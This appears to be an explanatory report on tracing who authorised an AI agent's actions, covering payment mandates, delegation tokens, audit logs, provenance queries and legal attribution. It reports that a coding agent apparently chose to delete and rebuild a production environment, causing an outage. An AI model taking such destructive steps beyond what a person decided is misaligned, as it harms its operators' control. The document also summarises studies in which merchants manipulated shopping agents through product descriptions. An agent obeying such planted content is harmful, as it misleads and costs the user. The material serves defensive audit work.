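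The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the price range in the currency's smallest unit, but one of its examples uses 100.50 as the maximum. Lena's limit of €10,000 should appear as 1,000,000, which an investigator expecting euros would read as €1 million.

AP2 might not have prevented the payment to the false account. Its first version was mainly for cards, with direct bank transfers planned for later. Its payee field contains an identifier, a name and optionally a website, but no account number. A mandate could therefore name the right supplier while the money went to a different account, unless the payment provider looked up the account from the supplier's identifier.

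In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hashes and compares the mandates with the receipts. To protect privacy, the agent shows each party only the limits relevant to its check and provides only hashes of the rest. The merchant's copy may therefore be incomplete, and the investigator may need the agent's copy to read the whole mandate. AP2 leaves others to decide how long these files must be kept.

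### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

Researchers have found that an attacker can often influence the agent before anyone signs, without tampering with the signatures. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), Debi and colleagues' study of the first version, concluded that correct cryptography doesn't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested what a dishonest merchant can do through its product descriptions. The tests used the small Google models that AP2's sample agents rely on by default, or a successor. In 90% of trials, the agent looked up another customer's payment details. In 56%, it produced a cart that didn't match what the merchant had displayed. In 73.3%, a false statement about a product led it to recommend a more expensive one. This last attack worked to some degree on all seventeen Google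 models in the study, but only 1.2% of the time on one of two models from other companies.

They propose tying each lookup to the user's session, which prevents the agent from naming another customer, and comparing the cart with a saved copy of the merchant's listing, which exposes added items and changed prices. Both checks worked in their tests without blocking any legitimate purchases. The saved listing would also help an investigator establish what was on offer.

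Neither check can detect a poor choice by the agent, because the cart still matches the listing exactly. Louck and colleagues propose that the agent ask the user before choosing the more expensive of two suitable products, unless the user has set a budget. That seems a reasonable compromise, but a merchant could still steer the agent towards any product below the budget.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to the current version of AP2 and rates eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. The researchers found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own. Their results therefore show which threats are possible, but not how often they occur. They also built a scanner that checks a firm's setup for these threats.

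Their analysis assumes that the trusted surface contains no language model, but treats faithful display as a requirement that an implementation can fail to meet. Marketplaces pose another difficulty, because a user may approve a purchase from the marketplace while an unseen seller supplies the product and sets the price. The mandate then correctly identifies the marketplace, but an investigator has to look elsewhere to identify the seller.

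### "Find me a cheap flight"

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without records that connect the request to the purchase, the user can't tell which agent was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

The wording of the user's original request matters. A user who says "find me a cheap flight" may want only a list of options. If the agent buys a ticket, some other record, such as an open mandate or an earlier consent, has to show that it had permission to make a purchase.

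The agent also has to turn "cheap" into a maximum price. If the ticket costs €2,400, the purchase would fail with a maximum of €300 but go through with a maximum of €3,000, and all the signatures would be valid. AP2 has no standard limit for cabin class or refunds. The product list doesn't help much, because the agent would have to know which tickets were acceptable before it started searching.

The complaint about cancellation is weaker than the one about business class. Cheap tickets are often non-refundable, so a user who asked for one could hardly assume otherwise, although the consent screen should still have shown the condition. An investigator can look for the point at which the request changed:

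| Where the request changed | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|
| Between the user's words and the mandate | The user's agent |
| Between the mandate and the order to the agency | The user's agent |
| Between the agency's order and its message to the airline | The agency's agent |
| Between the airline's offer and the ticket | The airline's agent |
| Nowhere, because the screen showed the business-class ticket and the user signed | The user, if the display was clear |

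Mandates alone don't contain enough information to complete this table. AP2 doesn't yet cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another, so the agency's instructions to the airline need a separate delegation record. Comparing the user's words with the mandate also requires a saved record of those words.

### New tools and unnamed subagents

An agent may change after the user has consented to it. Suppose Lena's consent lasted all year, and in June the firm gave the office agent a tool for editing suppliers' bank details. The authorization server could ask her again if the tool needed a new scope, but if the existing scope covered it, the agent could start using the tool without a new consent screen. An open mandate in AP2 would also stay valid, because it depends on the agent's key, which may not change when its software does.

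Blackburn and colleagues keep a separate registration record for each agent, with its permitted tools and version history. An investigator could use it to compare the agent Lena agreed to with the one that acted. The wording she saw is still the best test of her consent. Agreeing to "Pay this week's supplier invoices" doesn't include agreeing to edits to bank details, even if the agent's scope permits them.

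Asking users for consent again after every update would cause consent fatigue, so it makes more sense to ask only when a tool lets the agent do something that the original wording doesn't cover. Short-lived consents also help. AP2 recommends the earliest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task, and Lena's three-hour consent would have left little time for the office agent to change.

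Lena's consent also named the office agent but neither of its subagents. Liu and colleagues warn that agents may delegate to others without the user knowing. The consent screen in *OAuth 2.0 Extension* wouldn't cover the subagents either, because each request names a single agent. A subagent would need its own consent or a token exchange.

Silence about subagents could mean that Lena allowed them, didn't allow them, or never thought about them. A human agent generally needs the principal's permission to appoint a subagent, although circumstances can imply that permission. A similar rule seems sensible here. If a subagent belongs to the same firm and works within the same limits, naming it on the screen would help Lena little, and her consent can reasonably cover it. If another company runs the subagent, the invoices leave the firm, and she or the firm should explicitly decide whether to allow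 that. The redelegation rule that Blackburn and colleagues include in their record would remove the need to guess.

### Whether a signed mandate proves what the user wanted

AP2's documentation presents mandates as proof of the user's intent that the user can't credibly deny. Only the user can unlock the signing key, a screen without a language model displayed the content, and anyone can confirm that the content hasn't changed since then. The user therefore seems to have intended the purchase, or at least the limits.

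The user may have signed a mandate that the agent wrote. Under AP2's specification, the shopping agent assembles the mandate after working out what the user wants, by a process the specification doesn't cover. If the agent misunderstood the request, or a merchant misled it, the mistake is in the mandate before the user sees it. A careful user may notice, but the volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues often missed such problems when the prompt was short.

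People often sign documents that others wrote, and signing amounts to adopting the text. A borrower, for example, usually can't escape a loan agreement by arguing that the bank wrote it. But the signature doesn't show that the borrower asked for every term, and courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it. With a mandate, the drafter is the user's own agent, so it is much less clear who should bear the consequences of unclear wording.

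The confirmation screen is another weak point, because its text may not match the mandates to be signed. In one of AP2's sample requests to a digital wallet, the agent supplies the text and the mandates as separate objects, and the wallet has to make sure that they agree. An investigator should therefore keep the whole request and compare the two.

A mandate is strong evidence that the user agreed to a particular text, but weaker evidence that the text matched the original request. An investigator needs the user's own words to establish that match. AP2's earlier version had an Intent Mandate, which Louck and colleagues describe as a goal in free-form text. The current mandates have no field for the original request, and AP2 is designed to keep users' prompts private.

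A developer could put a hash of the prompt in the mandate and leave the prompt itself with the user. The merchant would learn nothing from the hash, provided the software added random data to the prompt before hashing it, so that nobody could find the prompt by guessing. In a dispute, the user could produce the prompt, and the hash would show that it was the original.

### Attribution in electronic transactions law

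A court may hold a user to a purchase without first deciding what the user wanted. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A party can show this in any manner, including by proving that a security procedure was effective.

The official comment on section 9 treats the actions of a person's electronic agent as the person's own, because the agent is a tool. The Act defines an electronic agent as an automated means of starting or answering transactions without a person's review. Section 14 adds that electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An airline could therefore argue that the business-class order was the traveller's act, even though the traveller never saw the ticket.

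"In any manner" means the law requires no particular kind of record, so a mandate, a sign-in log or a witness could all serve. A mandate has the advantage of connecting a security procedure to an exact text, but the airline might still have to show that the procedure worked, for example that only the traveller could unlock the phone.

Even if a court accepts that the order came from the traveller, its legal effect under Section 9 depends on the circumstances and any agreement between the parties. The court could therefore still consider whether the airline knew about the request for a cheap ticket. Section 10 lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct the mistake. It may not help this traveller, whose own agent made the mistake.

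Bank transfers follow different rules. If Lena's firm were American, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code would probably govern the 09:25 payment. Under that article, a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can often treat an order as the customer's, even if nobody at the firm authorised it. If an order's name and account number belong to different parties, the receiving bank may generally rely on the number, unless it knows about the mismatch. The bank could therefore generally rely on the account number, which Omar never saw, rather than the supplier's name on his screen.

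## Reconstructing who authorised an action

An investigator usually starts from an effect, here €14,000 missing from the firm's account, and works backwards to find who authorised it. This leaves only one path to follow, provided each record links to the record of the step that led to it, whereas starting from Lena's instruction at 09:00 would mean following every invoice the agents handled that morning.

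### From the payment back to Lena

1. Find the service's own entry for the effect. Note the time, the exact request and the identifier of the credential.
2. Identify the credential and the programs that could have presented it.
3. Look up its issuance: which party obtained it, through what kind of grant, and with which earlier token.
4. Follow the delegation chain back, one hop at a time, until it reaches a person.
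5. Replay the permission changes to find the grants in force when the agent acted.
6. Find any approval. Check that it covers this request and that the approver had the authority to give it.
7. Reconstruct what the approver saw and compare it with the request from step 1.
8. If the request contains a value that no approver saw, trace that value to its source.

The first step uses the service's entry because an agent's own account of what it sent may be wrong. Suppose the firm had used token exchange and kept every record these steps need, and that its rules allowed Omar to make exceptions of this size. The investigator would find the following:

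| Step | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Effect | The bank's entry for 09:25 | The firm's software client ordered €14,000 to the changed account number |
| 2. Credential | The token identifier in that entry | The token belongs to the firm's payment software |
| 3. Issuance | The bank's authorization server, then the payment software's log | The bank issued the token to the software alone, and the order came to the software from the payment subagent |
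| 4. Chain | The firm's token exchange log | The subagent had its authority from the office agent at 09:05, which had it from Lena at 09:00 |
| 5. Grants in force | Permission changes up to 09:25 | Up to €10,000 per payment, and up to €15,000 for this invoice |
| 6. Approval | The 09:22 approval and the rules that morning | Omar approved the exception and was entitled to |
| 7. Screen | The stored prompt layout and its values | Omar saw the supplier and the amount, but no account number |
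| 8. Source | The record of what the agents read | The account number came from an email |

The firm had authorised the amount, but there is no record that anyone approved the new account. That doesn't prove nobody approved it. Somebody might have phoned the supplier and confirmed the number without writing anything down, so the investigator still has to ask Omar and whoever maintains the suppliers' details.

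The trail is most likely to break at step 3, where it crosses from the bank's records into the firm's. The bank issued its token through a client credentials grant, so its server has no record of a person or earlier token. The two logs need a value in common. European bank transfers already have a suitable field, an end-to-end reference of up to 35 characters that the payer chooses and the banks pass on unchanged. If the payment software put a unique reference there and logged it beside the subagent's token identifier, the investigator could match the entries without comparing times. The recipient, in this case whoever opened the false account, also sees the reference, so it should be a random string.

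### Forty agents with one key

Now suppose that 40 of the firm's agents send orders straight to the bank with the same API key. The bank's entry identifies only the key, so any of the 40 could have sent the payment order. The firm's activity logs narrow this to the 6 that were active in the minute of the payment. The investigator still can't tell which delegation chain, grants or approval to check, because these may differ for each agent.

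Even the list of six agents is uncertain. The investigator can rule out an agent with no entries in that minute only if its log is complete. If the bank's and the firm's clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds in either direction, the investigator also has to search two minutes instead of one, and more agents may have been active then.

Even if five of the six agents had a limit of €10,000 and the other had Omar's exception, the investigator can't conclude that the agent with the exception sent the €14,000 payment. The bank didn't enforce those limits on the shared key, so any of the six could have sent the order. Ruling out the other five assumes that the sender kept within its permissions, which is what the investigator is trying to establish.

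The investigator may still be able to answer some questions. If all six agents were working for Lena, she is the principal whichever of them paid. If Omar's approval includes a hash of the order and the name of the agent that proposed it, the investigator can identify the proposer, although another agent could have sent the order. A gateway that logged each agent's outgoing requests would make it possible to identify the sender. Separate keys would do the same with less work, and would also let the firm stop one agent after an incident instead of cutting off all forty that share a key.

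### Who records what

The audit architecture of Kühlewind and Birkholz, in its version of 7 September 2026, is an attempt to make this kind of reconstruction routine across organisations. Each party records its own part of a task, and no central observer has to see everything. Applied to the payment, the records would be:

| Record | Who produces it | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The software that faces the user | Lena's instruction and Omar's approval |
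| Delegation | The agent that passes authority on | The office agent's two hops at 09:05 |
| Authorization transition | The system that registers the change | The exception at 09:22 |
| Action | The agent, where the action takes effect | The order at 09:25 |
| Service | The outside service | The bank's entry |

A delegation record contains the party passing authority on, the recipient, the scope and any constraints, such as an end time. No later party may remove or reorder the earlier ones. An action record for the payment, in the draft's sample format, would look roughly like this:

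```
{
  "event_id": "act-0925",
  "trace_id": "trace-0900",
  "parent_id": "int-0922",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": {"type": "agent", "id": "payment-subagent"},
  "on_behalf_of": {"type": "user", "id": "lena"},
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "bank",
    "operation": "create_payment"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["lena", "office-agent", "payment-subagent"]
}
```

The sample also has fields for the time, the scope and its expiry. It has none for the arguments of the call, so a firm that copied it exactly would record that the subagent made a payment, but not the amount or the account number. The firm could add a hash of the order. The service record is less settled than the others, because it appears in the overview but not among the four record types that the draft describes. An investigator needs it to check the agent's version of events.

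The draft's examples, which all share one trace identifier, also show how replaying records can expose a problem. At 10:00 an agent creates a calendar event using permission to write to the calendar, but the record granting that permission is from 10:02. At 10:01 the same agent lets a subagent send email, though no record shows that the agent could send email itself. The examples are presumably separate illustrations, but an auditor who found them in a real log would have to report an unauthorised action and a delegation that widened authority, or else conclude that records were missing.

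### How a trace identifier travels

Engineers already use trace identifiers to find slow or broken steps in large systems. The usual format is Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It works as follows:

1. The first program in a task generates a random trace identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits and a shorter identifier for its own step.
2. It sends both with its request to the next program, in a header called `traceparent`.
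3. The next program keeps the trace identifier but generates a new step identifier.
4. It logs its own step identifier and the one it received, which becomes its parent.
5. It passes the trace identifier and its own step identifier on.

An investigator can collect every entry with the same trace identifier and use each entry's parent to put the steps in order. But the format contains nothing about people or permissions. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest adding headers for the current actor, the party it acts for, the delegation chain and the authorization state. This information could instead go in a single header or inside the access token.

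The identifier is more trustworthy in the token than in an ordinary header, because the authorization server signs the token, while any program can write anything in a header. If the invoice subagent copied the trace identifier into its own payment order, the order would appear among the records of Lena's task. The identifier would be correct, but the subagent would still have no authority to pay. Investigators should therefore use trace identifiers to find records and grants to establish authority.

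Existing tracing systems also have features that don't suit an audit. To save space, many keep only a sample of traces, perhaps one in a hundred. That is enough to find a slow database, but the trace of a particular payment may not have been kept. A service may start a new trace when a request arrives from outside, so the bank's identifier might not match the firm's. Each step normally has one parent, but the 09:25 payment depended on both Lena's delegation and Omar's approval. Some tracing software handles this with extra links between steps. The sample records in the audit draft have only one parent field, so the firm would have to choose which of the two to record there.

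### A log keeper other than the agent

An agent that keeps its own log could omit a step, describe it wrongly or delete the file. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider such a log useful for monitoring but not enough to settle a dispute with an outsider. They therefore keep the records in an audit store separate from the agent, so that an auditor can work without trusting the agent.

The draft isn't entirely consistent about how separate the store has to be. In one passage, accountability requires an independent auditing service. Elsewhere, each agent may run its own store and exchange records with the agents it deals with, which the draft acknowledges puts more trust in the agent's operator. The program that hosts an agent may also be its recorder, which the draft acknowledges lets the two collude. For Lena's firm, a sensible minimum is a store that the agents can add records to but not change,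 run by staff who don't run the agents.

Attestation also makes records harder to falsify, by providing evidence about the software that produced them. Typically, a machine measures its running software, for example by hashing it, and signs the result, and a separate verifier compares the measurement with known good values. If someone had replaced the payment software with a version that swapped account numbers, the measurement would have been different. Attestation wouldn't have detected the false invoice email, because the email changed what the agent read without changing the software. The weakest form of attestation is an agent's signature on its own statement. If a record has no attestation, the draft allows that absence to be recorded, so that an auditor doesn't mistake an unchecked record for a checked one.

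The other mechanism is an append-only log. Parties can add entries to it, but nobody can change or remove an entry without detection. Such logs usually hash each record, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until a single hash covers every record. The log's operator signs that final hash. To prove that a record is in a log of a million, the operator supplies about 20 other hashes, which anyone can use to recompute the signed hash. A party that registers a record gets a receipt that it can show later.

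The receipt protects against records invented afterwards. If Omar had never approved the payment, the firm couldn't write an approval the next day and get a receipt timed 09:22. But a receipt proves only that the record existed when it was registered. If the firm sent its records to the log at 18:00, the receipt couldn't show that Omar's approval came before the payment. Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network allows. The firm would do better to wait for the approval's receipt before paying.

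An append-only log preserves false records as well as true ones, and it can't reveal events that nobody registered. Its operator might also show different histories to different people. The draft suggests registering important records with several logs and checking that the logs agree.

The draft also lists three problems it doesn't solve: a hostile service that refuses to record what happened at its end, collusion among all the parties to produce a consistent set of false records, and the behaviour of the model itself. Complete records would let the firm show where the false account number entered, but they wouldn't have made the subagent question it.

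### A refusal in July and a session in November

In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a "birds of a feather" session on agent auditing at its summer meeting. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether enough people want to form a working group and what it would work on. The charter that Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026) covered an architecture, data formats, protocol extensions and deployment advice. It left auditing policy and legal compliance to others.

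The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, according to the request's public history, which gives no reason. The session took place at the IETF's San Francisco meeting of 14 to 20 November. The agenda set aside 90 minutes, a third of it for open discussion of the scope and charter. Speakers presented the architecture and three uses: private users, cloud systems in companies, and the auditing of audio and text. The chairs excluded presentations of particular solutions. They also listed five related IETF efforts, including the groups on OAuth, attestation and append-only logs, so one open question was how much work remained for a new group.

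A session of this kind can't adopt a draft or create a working group. That takes a charter approved by the IETF's leadership, usually after weeks or months of review. The architecture therefore remained an individual proposal and its record formats have no official standing, but a firm can already use its division of roles.

### The delegation chain as a graph query

The W3C published a general vocabulary for the history of data, called PROV, in 2013, long before the current agents. It distinguishes activities, such as a payment, from entities, such as an invoice, and from agents, which can be people, organisations or programs. One of its relations, `actedOnBehalfOf`, connects an agent to the party that gave it authority and keeps some responsibility for the result. In this vocabulary, the payment's chain is:

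```
ex:payment-0925      prov:wasAssociatedWith  ex:payment-subagent .
ex:payment-subagent  prov:actedOnBehalfOf    ex:office-agent .
ex:office-agent      prov:actedOnBehalfOf    ex:lena .
ex:lena              prov:actedOnBehalfOf    ex:firm .
```

An investigator can then find everyone on whose behalf the subagent acted with a short query in SPARQL, the standard query language for such data:

```
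SELECT ?party WHERE {
  ex:payment-0925  prov:wasAssociatedWith   ?actor .
  ?actor           prov:actedOnBehalfOf+    ?party .
}
```

The plus sign makes the database follow the relation for one or more steps, so the query returns the office agent, Lena and the firm. The same query works for a chain of ten hops. It also follows every branch, which matters because delegation paths between agents can split and merge, as Surapani and colleagues note. Because the query returns both Lena and the firm, nobody has to choose between them to fill a single field for the principal.

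Omar is correctly absent from the result because the subagent wasn't acting on his behalf. PROV would represent his approval as an entity that the payment used and that is attributed to him. The `wasDerivedFrom` relation can connect the order to the invoice email. The investigator would find Omar's approval and the source of the account number with a second query over these relations, so one database can hold both the path of authority and the path of content.

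The short form of `actedOnBehalfOf` doesn't record which task a delegation covers. If the firm gave all fifty of the subagent's runs one identifier, and one run had worked for another manager, the query would return that manager too. To avoid this, the firm can use PROV's longer form, which names the activity the delegation covers, or give each run its own identifier. An empty result could mean either that the agent had no authority or that nobody recorded the delegation, because this kind of database treats a missing statement as unknown rather than false.

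### Five assumptions behind a complete reconstruction

The claim that investigators can reconstruct who authorised an agent's action depends on all of the following:

- Every hop leaves a record.
- No two agents share a key.
- Each approval is bound to the action it allowed.
- Clocks and identifiers match well enough to join the records.
- The records survive until somebody needs them.

If each assumption held for 95% of actions, and failures were independent, all five would hold for about 77% of actions. Real failures tend to cluster, because a firm that shares keys is likely to be careless about its records too. Surapani and colleagues conclude that few documented deployments reliably make an agent's actions traceable to a person, limit them to what that person delegated and let the person contest them afterwards.

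### Hops made with cookies and API keys

Many hops never involve a delegation token. In a May message to an IETF mailing list, Sweeney (2026) describes an agent that shops for one person across many retail sites. Some of these sites don't offer OAuth and recognise a customer only by a session cookie, a string the site gives the browser after sign-in and then accepts in place of a password. The agent presents the customer's cookie, so the shop's log attributes the agent's actions to the customer. Sweeney, who is building a product for this situation, asked the proposed group to define a receipt tied to the content of each action, whether or not the site uses OAuth, and to give guidance on chains in which some hops use cookies or API keys.

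In reply, Kühlewind (2026) said that composing delegation chains was outside the group's scope, but agreed that the auditing architecture should also work with other kinds of authorization. That limit is defensible for an auditing group, but it leaves this hop without a common format.

The agent's operator can fill part of the gap with a gateway that holds the cookie and logs each request, as it can for older services that accept only API keys. If the gateway also stored the order number from the shop's reply, an investigator could later match its log to the shop's records. The shop would still have to rely on the operator's account of everything that happened before a request reached the gateway. If the agent can get the cookie another way, such as through the customer's own browser, the gateway's log won't be complete.

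### What organisations report about tracing

Surveys suggest that shared and permanent keys are common. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, questioned 285 IT and security professionals in autumn 2025 for Strata Identity, a company that sells identity software. Only 28% said their organisation could trace an agent's actions back to a person in all its environments. Agents used fixed API keys in 44% of the organisations and shared service accounts in 35%. The association also surveyed 228 professionals in a study paid for by the identity company Aembit, and more than two-thirds said they couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

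Both sponsors sell products for this problem, and people who answer such surveys may be more worried about it than others, so the results may overstate it. The results could also understate it, since respondents were describing an ability they may never have tested. A firm can get a better answer by choosing ten past actions at random, running the whole procedure on each and noting where it stops.

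### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

Evidence that binds an approval to an action matters most when people disagree about what went wrong. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption of an AWS service the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon blamed user error, namely misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected a tool for examining costs, in one region. It added that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

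The two accounts are less far apart than they seem. An agent can choose a destructive step and still succeed only because a person's permissions were too broad. What they leave open is whether anyone decided on the deletion itself:

| If the records showed | The fault would lie mainly with |
|---|---|
| The engineer asked Kiro to delete the environment | The instruction, and the permissions that allowed it |
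| The engineer approved a prompt that described the deletion | The approval |
| The engineer approved a vague prompt | The design of the prompt |
| A standing rule let Kiro proceed without asking | Whoever wrote the rule |

Neither public account reproduces the instruction, the prompt or the role's permissions, so an outsider can't tell which of these rows applies. "User error" could describe several of them. Amazon's investigators may well know the answer, but for everyone else the explanation comes from a company that sells both the agent and the cloud service.

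Amazon's point that a person could have done the same damage by hand is fair about permissions, but it doesn't settle who authorised the deletion. A person who types a deletion command has decided to run it, whereas when an agent sends the command, separate evidence is needed to show whether a person made that decision.

### Clocks and identifiers

Matching clocks is the easiest of the five assumptions to satisfy. Networked computers can keep their clocks within a fraction of a second of each other, and Omar approved the payment three minutes before it was made. But if the bank's clock were four minutes slow, its entry would read 09:21, a minute before Omar's approval, and the payment would look unauthorised. References to earlier events guard against this, because an order that contains the identifier of Omar's approval can't have come before it.

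Identifiers more often fail to match across systems, because naming conventions differ and firms use pseudonyms to protect privacy. The easiest precaution is to record which identifier replaces which when a request passes between systems, while both are still available.

### How long the records last

Article 19 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep the automatically generated logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can require a different period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial regulation already requires. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a later starting date for the high-risk duties but no change to the six-month minimum.

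Paying supplier invoices isn't high-risk under the Act, so Lena's firm has no such minimum. Its software's default settings may determine how long it keeps logs instead. AWS keeps the free event history in CloudTrail for 90 days, and Microsoft Entra keeps sign-in logs for 30 days with a paid licence or 7 without one, unless the customer exports them. The firm can trace the whole path only until the first log it needs is deleted. If it relied on Entra's sign-in logs to connect an agent to Lena and didn't export them, it would lose that connection after a month, even if it kept every other log for years.

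Disputes can take much longer. EU payment rules generally give a customer up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, although a business may agree on a different limit with its bank. Tax and accounting laws require firms to keep invoices for years. After a year, the firm would probably still have the €14,000 invoice and the bank statement, but perhaps no evidence of who authorised the payment.

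Prompts and logs contain personal data, which the GDPR allows firms to keep only as long as they need it. The firm could therefore delete most of the conversation after a few months and keep the delegation, the limits, the approval and the prompt's contents for as long as someone could dispute the payment. It also has to keep whatever makes those records readable, including old policy versions, public keys and the list that connects identifiers to people.
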